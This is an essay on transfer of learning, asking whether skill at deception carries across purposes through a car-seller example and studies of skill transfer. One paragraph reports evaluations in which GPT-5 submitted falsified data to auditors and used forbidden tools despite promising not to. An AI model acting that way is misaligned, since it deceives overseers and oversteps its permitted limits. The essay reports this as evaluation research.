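# Transfer of learning and whether skill at deception carries over from one purpose to another

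## Skill, purpose and transfer: what the question asks

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, largely because schooling depends on it. Pupils learn in classrooms and then need to use what they learned there at home and at work. The question also applies to skills that schools don't teach, such as deception. Someone who has become good at deceiving others for one purpose, such as making money, may or may not be better than other people at deceiving for an unrelated purpose, such as sparing a relative worry. A lot depends on what the person learned, which could be a few stock lines, how to keep a straight face, how to notice suspicion, or just how to feel relaxed about lying.

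### Kinds of transfer

Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer Of Learning*, define transfer broadly, as any effect of learning in one context, or with one set of materials, on performance in another. For example, someone who can already drive a car learns to drive a truck more quickly. Perkins and Salomon concede that no sharp line divides transfer from ordinary learning, since any later occasion differs a little from the lesson, if only in the time of day. In practice, people speak of transfer when the change is big enough that success is in some doubt. A student who gets the grammar right on an English test shows transfer only if their everyday speech improves too.

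Transfer is positive when earlier learning helps and negative when it hurts. An English speaker learning German experiences both, because many German words look familiar but the speaker keeps using English word order where it is wrong. Perkins and Salomon think such interference mostly troubles beginners, who correct for it with experience.

Luchins and Luchins found a clearer case of negative transfer in an experiment that the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) summarises. People had to measure out a set amount of water using three jars of different sizes. One group first worked through five problems that could all be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, that gives 127 − 21 − 3 − 3. Later problems also had a much shorter solution. With jars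 of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Every adult who had not done the five practice problems used the short method, while 74% of the adults who had done them used the long one.

The other distinction is between near and far transfer. Near transfer is to a task much like the practised one, as when a garage mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine hardly differs from the old. Far transfer is to a task that has little in common with the practised one. Perkins and Salomon's example is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre of the board to politics. They describe near and far as intuitive notions with no strict measure, and more than thirty years later Rennie and Astle (2025), in *Up, down, and all around?*, still found no generally accepted way to work out how close two tasks are.

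Surface similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee transfer either. Rennie and Astle trained people on memory tasks that were almost identical. Everyone saw an array of coloured arrows, and after a pause one group reported how an arrow's colour had changed while another reported how its tilt had changed. Practice at judging colour didn't improve people's judgement of tilt, or vice versa, and there were some signs of negative transfer between the tasks.

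### Purpose and method

Kenrick's 2023 doctoral thesis on lying as a skill, *My Mum was a cop…*, adopts a definition of deception that covers any communication the communicator knows to be inaccurate or misleading. It counts omissions, half-truths and failed attempts. Counting failed attempts matters here because a definition that required success would exclude unskilled deceivers.

A deception has a purpose (what the deceiver wants to achieve) and a method (how the deceiver goes about it). The two are easy to confuse. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, lists the forms of deception that researchers have named over five decades, including altruistic lies, omissions, evasions and exaggerations. An altruistic lie is named for its purpose and an evasion for its method, so the same remark can be both.

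In case A, a car seller who works on commission practises deception for some years, learning to hide faults from buyers, to keep the test drive off the hill where the gearbox slips and to answer a question about rust with a remark about the new tyres. In case B, the seller hides the same faults from the same kind of buyers, but now does it to raise money for a charity, so only the purpose has changed. In case C, the seller is ill and hides the illness from family, so the purpose, the thing hidden, the listeners and the setting have all changed.

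Case B isolates the effect of purpose. If the seller deceives as well for the charity as for the commission, changing the purpose does little to the skill. Case C can't show this by itself, because any of its four changes might explain why a seller fails at home. But it is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a practised deceiver is dangerous in general.

Even in case B, the purpose of a lie can itself affect how hard the lie is to tell. Burgoon argues that lies take more mental effort when the liar has a lot to gain, or a lot to lose if caught, whereas small fibs come easily. In the experiments Burgoon reviews, people who were tempted by a gain and had little time to think sometimes lied faster than they told the truth. When the experimenters drew attention to social bonds, lies that helped the group came faster than lies that helped only the liar. So the seller might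 find the charity lie easier or harder for reasons unrelated to how much skill carried over. A fair comparison would keep the sum of money and the penalty for getting caught the same in both cases.

### Skill and willingness

Skill is how well a person can deceive, and willingness is how readily the person chooses to. Either could carry over to a new purpose without the other. Suppose the seller refuses to lie for the charity, feeling that good causes deserve honestly raised money. The refusal would not show that the seller's ability had failed to transfer, so counting lies is not enough to measure skill. Conversely, a seller who has grown comfortable with lying might lie to the family and do it badly.

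There is decent evidence that these are separate things. Makowski, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *The structure of deception*, had 716 people in Singapore rate themselves on statements such as "I can lie well" and "I lie when necessary". A model with four dimensions fitted the answers better than a model with one. The four were how able people thought they were at lying, how often they lied, how wrong or unpleasant they found it, and how far their readiness to lie depended on the circumstances. The dimensions are somewhat correlated, and people who call themselves good liars also tend to report lying more. But these are self-ratings, so a boastful person could score high on ability without being a good liar.

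Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, measured skill by performance instead. In their study, 75 adults sat in circles of five and took turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds on topics such as animal testing. A screen instructed each speaker to give a real or a false opinion, and the other four judged whether the statement was true. The best performers could win £50. The researchers also measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the "Dark Triad" of traits that psychologists associate with an inclination to manipulate others. None of the three predicted who lied well. People who considered lying more acceptable lied slightly better, but the correlation was about 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the differences in how well people lied.

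Wright and colleagues suggest that people who accept lying do more of it and so get more practice. They also considered whether such people feel less guilt and so give less away, but acceptance of lying had no significant link to the guilt and anxiety that participants reported. The practice explanation is plausible, but the correlation can't establish it, since people who discover that they lie well may also come to think lying is fine.

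The same question arises about AI models, because a model that learned to deceive for one goal might be able to do so for another. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, and broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. The goals that the testers wrote into its instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour. In a person, we would call this a finding about willingness, and it leaves open whether a model that became good at deceiving under one goal could use that ability under a different one.

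### The parts of a lie

Deception takes several skills, and each could transfer independently of the others. For example, a car buyer might ask the seller whether the car has ever been in an accident.

To lie, the seller first has to hold back the truth. In *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) favour an account in which hearing the question brings the true answer to mind, usually without effort. The seller then decides to lie and has to suppress that answer, which is harder the more familiar it is. In one of their experiments, people had the most trouble lying about well-practised truths.

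Next the seller needs a plausible false account. Liars often save effort by changing the truth as little as possible, so the seller may describe a collision as "a scratch on the bumper". The account then has to stay consistent with itself and with whatever the listener already knows or might find out. The seller has to avoid contradictions for an hour or so, but the family in case C will ask again next week, compare notes, and notice the appointment card on the fridge.

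Meanwhile, the seller is judging what the buyer believes, including whether the buyer has noticed the mismatched paint and whether a pause meant doubt. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the understanding that other people have beliefs and wants that can differ from one's own. Lying is hardly possible without it, and a Kendall Hunt textbook chapter on how children come to lie lists it first among the abilities they must develop.

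The last part is controlling voice and face. This may be the hardest to improve by practice because, as Walczyk and colleagues point out, listeners can see a liar's expression and hear the tone of voice better than the liar can. Kenrick notes more generally that a chess player quickly finds out whether a move was bad, whereas a liar often never learns whether the listener believed the lie.

Practice changes the mix. Walczyk and colleagues propose that a rehearsed liar no longer decides to lie and invents something, but remembers to lie and recalls a prepared answer, adjusting it to fit the moment. Both are less work. If so, a good part of what the seller has learned in case A may be a stock of ready answers about gearboxes and rust. Those answers are as usable in case B as in case A, and useless in case C, where only the more general parts could help. (One long-standing theory holds that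 the parts two tasks share are all that ever transfers.)

Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, tested 400 Polish adults on three basic mental abilities usually thought to support lying: inhibition for suppressing the truth, working memory for keeping the story straight, and task switching for moving between the true and false parts. The participants also argued for and against their real views. None of the three abilities predicted whose lies readers believed. Only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, made a difference, and only for spoken statements, which people had no time to prepare. The judges read these statements as transcripts, so the experiment left out voice and face. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a liar with a good memory is a good liar.

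### How researchers measure transfer

In the basic design of a transfer study, researchers test people on several tasks, have them practise one, and then test them again. Improvement at the practised task is a practice effect, and improvement at the unpractised tasks is transfer.

People can improve for many reasons besides training, such as having seen the test before, expecting to do better or enjoying the attention. A group that waits for three months shares only the first of these with the trained group. Researchers therefore use an active control group, which does a different activity for the same length of time, so that expecting to improve can't explain the result.

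Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, found no transfer from a brain-training app to any of their tests, including one that closely resembled some of the app's games. They randomly assigned healthy people aged 60 to 84 to three months with either the brain-training app or an app of card and board games, and told both groups the same thing about the aim of the study. The 99 people in the main analysis trained for an average of about 42 hours each. In the brain-training app, the average memory score rose from 262 to 435 out of 1,000. The brain-training group also got faster on a separate test, which required pressing the key that matched the position of an X on the screen, improving from 0.602 seconds to 0.547. Without a comparison group, this would look like transfer, but the group that played card and board games improved by about the same amount,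 from 0.597 seconds to 0.540.

*How the Design of Technology-Mediated Cognitive Training Paradigms Impacts Efficacy*, a 2026 review of training for survivors of childhood cancer, reports that researchers disagree about what counts as an active control. It also reports that more intense and believable placebos have not consistently produced bigger gains. This gives some reason to think expectation matters less than people feared, though studies still need a comparison group.

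To compare trials that used different tests, researchers convert each result to an effect size. The usual one, written *g*, is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

$$g = \frac{M_{\text{trained}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD}$$

A small correction for sample size usually follows. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, a *g* of 0.14 means that the trained group scored about two points higher than the comparison group. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in people with mild cognitive impairment, pooled six trials with 376 participants and found a *g* of 0.14 for near transfer straight after training, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.50. On the 15-point scale, that interval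 runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven, so the data can't rule out that the training had no effect. Pooled figures also hide differences between the studies. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), argue that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided, because studies of it differ along nine dimensions.

A proper test of the car seller's case would have one group practise hiding cars' faults for pay while an active control group spent the same hours describing the same cars honestly. Both groups would then hide faults to benefit a charity, and later hide an illness. Transfer would be the gap between the groups on each new task, measured in standard deviations.

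Choosing what to score is harder, because the obvious measure is whether listeners believe the lie, and listeners are poor judges. Wright and colleagues' participants were right 51.5% of the time, about what guessing gives, and Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 247 samples that puts the average at 54%. Since beginners' lies already go undetected about half the time, a trained liar has little room to stand out, and Kenrick objects that fooling such judges hardly proves expertise. Kenrick instead compares each person's lies with the same person's truths and counts a smaller difference as greater skill. Wright and colleagues' participants took 5.5 seconds on average to begin a lie and 4.1 to begin a true statement. Practice might shrink this gap, and an experimenter can then check whether the gap stays small when the purpose of the lie changes.

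## Shared elements: the theory that only common parts transfer

Whether a trained liar keeps the advantage when lying for a new purpose depends on what the practice changed. An old view, the doctrine of formal discipline, holds that hard practice strengthens the mind as a whole, much as lifting weights strengthens an arm. Schools relied on this doctrine when they taught Latin and geometry to pupils who would never need either, expecting the effort to sharpen attention and reasoning for everything else. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, traces the doctrine back to Plato's *Republic*. If deception worked this way, the car seller who hides faults for commission (case A) would be building a general ability to lie, as useful on relatives as on buyers.

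### Guessing areas and marking words

In 1901 the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested this sort of claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They had six people guess the areas of paper shapes, with a card of three squares of known size to help them. The six then practised on rectangles alone for a thousand guesses or more, checking the true area after each guess. Afterwards they guessed the areas of the original shapes again, without checking.

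By the end of practice, the six people's estimates of the rectangles' areas were off by an average of about 4 square centimetres or less. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, average errors ranged from about 5 to 21 square centimetres, and two of the six did worse than before they practised. Most also became less accurate on rectangles of the practised shape once they could no longer check each answer.

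The person with the most transfer, known only as Be., cut the average error on the other shapes from 28 square centimetres to 5.2. Be. had noticed during practice that the guesses tended to be too low and got into the habit of correcting for it, which works as well for a triangle as for a rectangle.

In another set of experiments, five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them on words with other pairs of letters, on misspelled words and on capital As scattered among other capitals. Speed carried over better than accuracy, perhaps because people had learned how to move their eyes along a line. Accuracy improved most clearly on words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair. Eight other people took the same kind of test twice with no training in between. They were a little faster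 the second time but missed more words, so part of the trained group's gain in speed probably came from repeating the test.

One person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time for the task by 30% and halved the errors. When the same person then marked other parts of speech, the time fell by about 3% and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", and that practice probably spreads only where two tasks contain identical elements. They called their experiments rough and warned against reading much into any one person's record. They had few participants, and the pages used before and after training differed in difficulty. Still, if hours of marking verbs had strengthened a general power of attention, participants would probably have improved more at marking prepositions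 than they did.

The National Research Council describes a more extreme case from 1980. A college student practised remembering strings of digits for well over a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. The student knew a lot about running and had learned to hear the digits as race times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When given strings of letters, the student could again remember only about seven.

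### Counting rules

On Thorndike's theory, Latin makes French easier because many of the words are alike. Shared words are easy to identify, but it is less clear what the elements of a skill are, or when two of them count as identical. In the 1980s the psychologists Kevin Singley and John Anderson proposed that the element is the production rule, a theory they develop at length in their 1989 book on transfer. A production rule is a unit of skill of the form "if this is the goal and situation, do that". One rule for using a text editor might be "if the goal is to delete a line and the cursor is on that line, press control-K". On their theory, a skill is a large collection of such rules, and two skills overlap to the extent that they share rules.

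Taatgen describes Singley and Anderson's experiment to test this. They recruited students from a secretarial school, who could type well but had never used a text editor, and had them edit text for three hours a day over six days. Two of the three editors, ED and EDT, were line editors, an old kind of program that shows one line at a time, so that changing "is" to "was" means typing a command such as `s/is/was/p`. The third, Emacs, showed a whole page with a movable cursor, like a modern word processor. Some students used Emacs throughout. Others spent four days on one line editor, or two days on each, before moving to Emacs for the last two. Another group only typed.

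To express the results, Singley and Anderson used a savings score that Katona had devised in 1940:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{M_{\text{learn}}(1) - M_{\text{transfer}}(n)}{M_{\text{learn}}(1) - M_{\text{learn}}(n)} \times 100\%$$

Here $M_{\text{learn}}(1)$ is the time beginners need on the first day, and $M_{\text{learn}}(n)$ is the time they need on day $n$ if they stay with the same editor. $M_{\text{transfer}}(n)$ is the time people need on day $n$ if they spent all the earlier days on a different editor. The score is the time saved by practising on a different editor, as a percentage of the time saved by practising on the same one.

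Beginners with ED needed 115 seconds per edit. People who had used ED for two days needed 44 seconds on the third, which is a saving of 71 seconds. People who had spent those two days on EDT needed 46 seconds when they first used ED on day 3, a saving of 69 seconds:

$$\frac{115 - 46}{115 - 44} \times 100\% = \frac{69}{71} \times 100\% \approx 97\%$$

If the EDT group had needed 115 seconds, as beginners did, the score would have been zero. If they had needed 130, it would have been −21%, which is negative transfer. A weakness of the score is that it compares people who switch editors with beginners on their first day, so anything else that two days at a computer teaches, including feeling at ease in the laboratory, also counts as transfer.

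To predict transfer, Singley and Anderson wrote out the rules that a user of each editor would need, working from an existing analysis of how people edit text. They then calculated the overlap between each pair of editors, giving more weight to rules that are used more often. For example, if a typical edit in the new editor applies rules 20 times, and 15 of those times the rule is one the user already learned in the old editor, the predicted transfer is 75%.

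Most of the learning turned out to be in the planning (the thinking before and between bursts of typing), so the comparison uses planning time only:

| What people planned | Practised editor | New editor | Transfer observed | Transfer predicted from shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to the right line | ED | EDT | 87% | 68% |
| Getting to the right line | EDT | ED | 91% | 75% |
| Getting to the right line | ED or EDT | Emacs | 61% | 39% |
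| Changing the line | ED | EDT | 105% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT | ED | 99% | 85% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT | Emacs | 62% | 27% |

The count of shared rules correctly predicts much more transfer between the two line editors than from a line editor to Emacs. But people transferred more than predicted in every row, and the gap is largest for the change of line in Emacs, where transfer was more than twice the prediction.

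### Smaller steps

Taatgen explains the shortfall by arguing that a whole rule is too big a unit. Deleting a line takes control-K in Emacs, `.d` in ED and `d` in EDT. In each editor, the user reads that a line has to go, checks that this is the moment to decide what to do, presses the right keys and moves on to the next stage. These could count as three different rules because the keys differ, even though the other steps are the same.

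Taatgen breaks rules down into steps that contain no task details, such as "control-K", which are kept separate and serve as input to the steps. Each step either compares two pieces of information or copies one from one place in the mind to another, for instance from what the person sees to what the person is trying to recall. The version of the theory that Taatgen implemented as a computer program has 1,188 possible comparisons and 504 possible copying steps.

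Learning consists of combining steps that often occur together. A beginner recalls and carries out each step separately, which is slow. With practice, pairs of steps become single units, and these join into longer ones until a specific rule forms with the details built in. The intermediate units, which don't yet contain those details, remain available for other tasks, and in this theory they produce the transfer.

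Taatgen compares counting from 2 to 5 with answering the question "Is a canary an animal?" To count, a person says "two", recalls which number comes after two, checks whether it is the end point, and if not says it and recalls the next. To answer the question, a person recalls that a canary is a bird, checks whether "bird" is the end point, and if not recalls that a bird is an animal. The two tasks share no content but use nearly the same loop of recalling and checking. Someone who had learned to count would need only one more act of fusion to master the first step of the canary task.

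When Taatgen applied the theory to the text editors, it predicted 66% transfer to Emacs for getting to the right line and 57% for changing it, much closer to the 61% and 62% that people showed. The program also reproduced how people sped up from day to day.

The same program suggests that the percentage of transfer falls as practice goes on, because late practice mostly builds specific rules. Taatgen cites two earlier studies that support this. If this also holds for lying, a seller in the second year may carry nearly as much skill at lying into life at home as one in the twentieth, because the extra years went into learning specifics such as what to tell a buyer about a worn clutch.

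Taatgen also uses the theory to explain some cases of far transfer. In an experiment by Chein and Morrison, people spent 20 sessions memorising letters while also judging whether strings of letters were words. Afterwards they were better at the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" while trying to ignore the word itself. Taatgen argues that they had learned to prepare. In the memory task they rehearsed the letters before they needed them, and in the Stroop task they focused on the ink before the word appeared. A simulated learner trained to prepare improved at both tasks, while one that only reacted did not. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some findings of this kind, so there may be less transfer to explain than Taatgen assumes. But deceivers also prepare answers before they are questioned, whatever the purpose of their deception.

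### An illustrative count for the car seller

Nobody has written out the rules of deceiving a car buyer, so this example uses invented numbers only to show how the theory works. Suppose a seller applies rules 20 times in a conversation with a buyer, and has learned all of those rules through years of selling for commission.

In case B, where the money goes to charity, nearly all of these rules still apply. Perhaps one use in 20 is new, because the buyer asks what the charity does with the money, so the overlap is 95%. The complete change of purpose hardly affects the count, which covers what the seller does and says, because very little of that mentions the purpose.

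In case C, an evening of hiding the illness at home might also use a rule 20 times, as follows:

| Part of the deception at home | Uses in an evening | Already learned, counting whole rules | Already learned, counting smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a prepared answer about health | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Remembering what each relative has heard | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping evidence out of sight | 2 | 0 | 1 |
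| Turning the talk to another subject | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keeping voice and face steady | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Watching for signs of doubt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 14 |

Counting whole rules gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. Counting smaller steps gives 14 out of 20, or 70%, because the steps of recognising a dangerous question and fetching a ready answer are the same whatever the answer is. The half credit in the first three rows is a guess.

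An experimenter could rearrange the savings formula to turn these percentages into testable predictions. Suppose beginners pause for 6 seconds before answering an awkward question, and people with long practice at that particular deception pause for 4. Practice saves 2 seconds, so the seller should pause for 6 − 0.95 × 2 = 4.1 seconds in case B. In case C, the pause should be 5.2 seconds if whole rules transfer and 4.6 seconds if smaller steps do.

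### Naming the elements afterwards

A critic could object that the theory can account for any amount of transfer, because any two tasks share some elements and differ in others, and a psychologist can pick which ones matter after seeing the result. Thorndike and Woodworth, for example, plausibly attributed the gains with *s* and *p* to the shared letter *s*, but they did so after seeing the gains. Had the gains been small, they could have pointed out that *p* was new.

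Writing out the rules largely answers this objection, because the count comes from an analysis of the tasks and can turn out wrong, as it did for Emacs. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports a stricter test, in which a rule model successfully predicted training time for two screen editors that differed only in whether the user gave the verb or the noun of a command first.

The criticism has more force against Taatgen's version. Smaller elements usually make tasks overlap more, so a theory with small enough elements can always account for more transfer. Taatgen admits that the modeller has some "wiggle-room" and that the theory had so far fitted existing results but made no predictions. Taatgen also set the speed of learning separately for each modelled experiment. The invented count for case C has the same problem, since it gives 40% or 70% depending on the size of the pieces. The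 95% for case B depends less on that choice, because the seller does almost exactly the same things as before and the overlap is high at any size.

Counting shared parts also ignores the ways an old skill can interfere with a new one. When experimenters gave people "perverse Emacs", a version of Emacs with the keys rearranged, their old habits got in the way. Taatgen attributes this to competition between old and new instructions. Similarly, the seller's cheerful change of subject works on a stranger but might make a spouse suspect that something is wrong. If so, some of the eight uses in the table that look like gains would hurt the seller.

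The theory may also oversimplify how overlap works. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Transfer asymmetry*, studies simple left and right responses using a model in which similarity depends on the features unique to each task as well as the shared ones. On this view, transfer from selling cars to hiding an illness could differ from transfer in the other direction, even though the shared parts are the same.

The National Research Council raises a broader objection, that the early theory left out the learner, including what people attend to and whether they work out a principle. Judd had already argued in 1908 that understanding a general principle helps people adapt to a changed task.

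### Rules with the goal inside

The most awkward objection for case B is that a production rule begins with a goal. If the seller has learned "if the goal is to earn commission and the buyer asks about rust, mention the new tyres", the rule should not fire when the seller is raising money for charity, even if the buyers and their questions are identical.

There is evidence that a skill can be tied to the goal it was practised for. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) cites a study by Kessler in which people learned the programming language LISP. Some practised working out what code would do, and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Both tasks need the same knowledge of LISP, but people were much better at the one they had practised. A later study also found an advantage for the practised task, along with some transfer to the other.

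Case B is not much like this, because the charity seller doesn't have to use their knowledge in reverse, as the LISP learners did. A closer parallel would be a fraud investigator who has spent years spotting sellers' tricks and then tries to sell a bad car. The investigator knows the same tricks as the seller but has practised spotting them rather than using them, so the theory predicts a disappointing first attempt.

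Case B depends on which goal the rule contains. According to Anderson (1985), production rules sit in a hierarchy of goals. Earning commission would be near the top and getting past the question about rust near the bottom. A rule tied to the lower goal will fire whatever the top goal is. Taatgen cites an experiment by Elio in which people learned a series of calculations for rating the pollution in a water sample. When Elio later kept the individual calculations but changed how they fitted together, people still did the familiar ones faster than new ones. In Taatgen's simulation, the learner makes each calculation its current task and stores a record of which larger procedure to return to. The rules for the calculation don't refer to that record. If lying works the same way, the rules for dodging the rust question need not refer to who gets the money.

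The purpose is more likely to be part of the decision to start deceiving. "If a sale is at risk, cover up the fault" is a rule about when to lie, and a seller who has only that rule might never think of lying at home, or might be caught off guard by a sister's question. Skill and willingness differ here too, since the seller could still be quite capable of telling the lie after deciding to.

We can't easily tell from case A alone which rules the seller has. Taatgen notes that someone learning a first text editor cannot tell whether a piece of knowledge belongs to that editor or to editing in general. Likewise, a seller who has only ever lied for commission cannot tell whether a piece of knowledge belongs to lying for commission or to lying in general. On Taatgen's theory, the seller probably has both a specific rule, which may include the commission, and the more general units it was built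 from. If the specific rule fails, the seller falls back on the general units and needs a little practice to build a new specific rule. In the editor experiment, people who switched from one line editor to the other were slightly slower on the first day and had caught up by the second.

An experimenter testing case B should therefore watch more than one sale. If the seller fumbled with the first few charity buyers but soon sold as smoothly as before, that would fit the theory well. If the fumbling went on for weeks, even though the cars and questions were the same, it would be hard to explain unless most of the rules included the purpose. In that case, counting what the seller says and does would be a poor way to predict transfer.

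## How far a change of purpose is on the scales of near and far transfer

Counting shared elements means listing everything the seller does. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* instead compares the circumstances in which people learn something with those in which they use it, on nine dimensions. Barnett and Ceci thought the long argument over whether far transfer happens had made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. One researcher might call a test far because it came a year after the lesson, and another because it took place in a shop.

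### What transfers

Three of the dimensions concern what transfers. One is the learned skill, which ranges from a fixed procedure, such as the steps of long division, to a general principle, such as checking that an answer is roughly the right size. The seller's remark about the new tyres is close to a procedure, while "answer a nearby question instead of the one they asked" is closer to a principle.

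The performance change is the kind of improvement a researcher looks for, which might be speed, accuracy or a better approach to the problem. This choice can determine whether a study finds transfer. If practice makes a seller quicker to answer but no more convincing, a researcher who times the answers will report transfer, but one who counts fooled buyers won't.

Memory demands are how much people have to bring to mind without help. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, splits transfer into recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it accurately and applying it. People can skip the first step if an experimenter tells them to use the method from the first session, but the seller gets no such hint at home.

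According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when people apply a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task requires little memory. The article's training study fits this pattern: people who practised learning names with faces also got better at recalling names with occupations, while the control group did not.

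### Where, when and what for

The other six dimensions describe the context. Knowledge domain is the subject matter, so a move from science to art is farther than one from biology to botany. Physical context is the place, which changes when a student revises in a library and answers questions in a classroom. Temporal context is the time between learning and use.

Functional context is the purpose a person uses the skill for. It changes when someone who learned percentages to pass an exam uses them to compare prices in a supermarket. Social context is whether people learn and perform alone or with others. Modality is the form the material takes, such as a lecture followed by a multiple-choice test.

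In the biology review's example, a student learns basic genetics in a course and, over the winter break, talks to a relative about the chance that the relative's child will have brown eyes. The review codes the subject as near and the place as far. It codes the time as near because the student took the course that semester, and the social context as near because one person learned the material and one person passes it on. The function changes from coursework to family news. The modality is far because the student goes from reading and exam answers to conversation.

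Someone else could reasonably code some of this differently. For example, a few weeks is a long time if the student hasn't thought about genes since the exam.

Two experiments in the same review show how flexible these judgements of distance can be. In one, students applied what they had learned about bat wings to the design of aeroplanes. In the other, students failed to transfer one idea in a textbook section on evolution to another idea in the same section. The review explains the difference by placing the two evolution ideas farther apart in knowledge domain than bat wings and aeroplanes. That may be right, but I doubt many people would have said so before seeing the results. Coders who already know a study's result can use distance to explain almost any outcome. Critics make the same complaint about identical elements.

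### Why one effect size misleads

If each of the six context dimensions could only be near or far, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, without counting differences in the type of skill, the measure or the memory demands. "Far transfer" could refer to any of the 63 combinations in which at least one dimension is far.

Suppose studies that test people in the same room an hour later find a *g* of 0.6, and studies that test them at work a year later find a *g* of 0. Averaging one study of each kind gives 0.3, which matches neither result. Averaging nine of the first kind and one of the second gives 0.54, although people transfer no better. Barnett and Ceci object to a single figure for this reason. They read the previous hundred years of research as showing substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but said that researchers had not tested the critical conditions for many key questions.

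A pooled figure can still be useful to a school that wants to know how well a type of training usually works, if the school would use the training much as the trials did. The figure is much less useful for the car seller, because each case involves one particular combination.

### The two cases on nine dimensions

The table compares each case with case A, selling for commission.

| Dimension | Case B: hiding the same faults for a charity | Case C: hiding an illness from family |
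|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | The whole skill, down to the line about the tyres | Only general parts, such as changing the subject |
| Performance change | Same: quick answers that buyers believe | Partly different: the story also has to hold for weeks |
| Memory demands | Low: the same questions prompt the same answers | Higher: the seller has to notice that a selling habit would help |
| Knowledge domain | Same: cars | Different: health |
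| Physical context | Same: the forecourt and the test drive | Different: home |
| Temporal context | Same | Same, if the seller is still in the trade when the illness starts |
| Functional context | Different: charity instead of commission | Different: family life instead of work |
| Social context | Same: one buyer or a couple | Different: several relatives who talk to one another |
| Modality | Same: conversation, face to face | Mostly the same, with some text messages |

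Case B differs on only one dimension, functional context, and the difference may be small. Functional context separates broad uses such as work, play and school, and selling a car for charity is much the same activity as selling one for any other reason. A deceiver's purpose can also change many times within a single context. At work, a seller might lie one day to win a bonus and the next to avoid being sacked.

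Case C moves on four of the six context dimensions, and it also changes what can transfer.

### Arithmetic in the market and at school

A change in one dimension could still matter a great deal. The National Research Council describes an older theory in which far transfer meant transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. By that definition, it is mostly a change of use that makes transfer far.

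Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested transfer between work and school in both directions and reported the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*, they began with 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. A researcher posing as a shopper would ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15 rupees a kilo, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the vegetables cost 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and hand back 163. By the second try, 95% to 98% of the children got problems like this right.

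The researchers then gave the same children a standard national maths test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and only 54% could get two subtractions of two-digit numbers right. The division figure may partly reflect lack of practice, since nothing in that sale needs long division. Lack of practice explains the subtraction figure less well, because these children were taking 37 from 200 for customers, which is no easier than taking one two-digit number from another. A second study, of 400 working children in Delhi, found the same pattern. Only about 15% of those who also went to school had average proficiency in maths.

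Children who did well at school had the opposite problem. The researchers tested 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, 96% could solve typical problems. When the researchers set the problems in a make-believe market, 60% could solve them, even with paper and unlimited time.

A third study gave both kinds of children in Delhi, more than 200 in all, the same range of tasks:

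| Task | Children who work in markets | Children who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Market sale, limited time, no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Division and subtraction with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

The gap between market and school children is much wider on the market sale (75 points) than on the written sums (14 points). The two groups may differ in other ways, such as family income, so the table alone can't show that work or school caused the difference. But each group did much worse when its familiar kind of problem came in an unfamiliar form.

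The market children calculate to serve customers and the pupils calculate to satisfy a teacher, but the form of the problem changes along with the purpose. This makes the result unclear as evidence against transfer across purposes. In the market, children work with weights and prices and do the several steps of a sale in their heads. At school, they work with written symbols, usually one operation at a time.

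The word problem helps to separate purpose from form. The children were answering a researcher's question, much as in a test, instead of selling anything, but the question was still about vegetables and prices. The market children did far better on it than the others, so at least part of what they had learned at work carried over to a new purpose when the problem kept a familiar form. They did worse than on the sale, but the drop can't be attributed to purpose alone, because the two problems may not have been equally hard.

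The make-believe market gives similar evidence from pupils. They weren't earning money there either, so their purpose had hardly changed, but presenting the problem differently cut the share of correct answers by 36 points.

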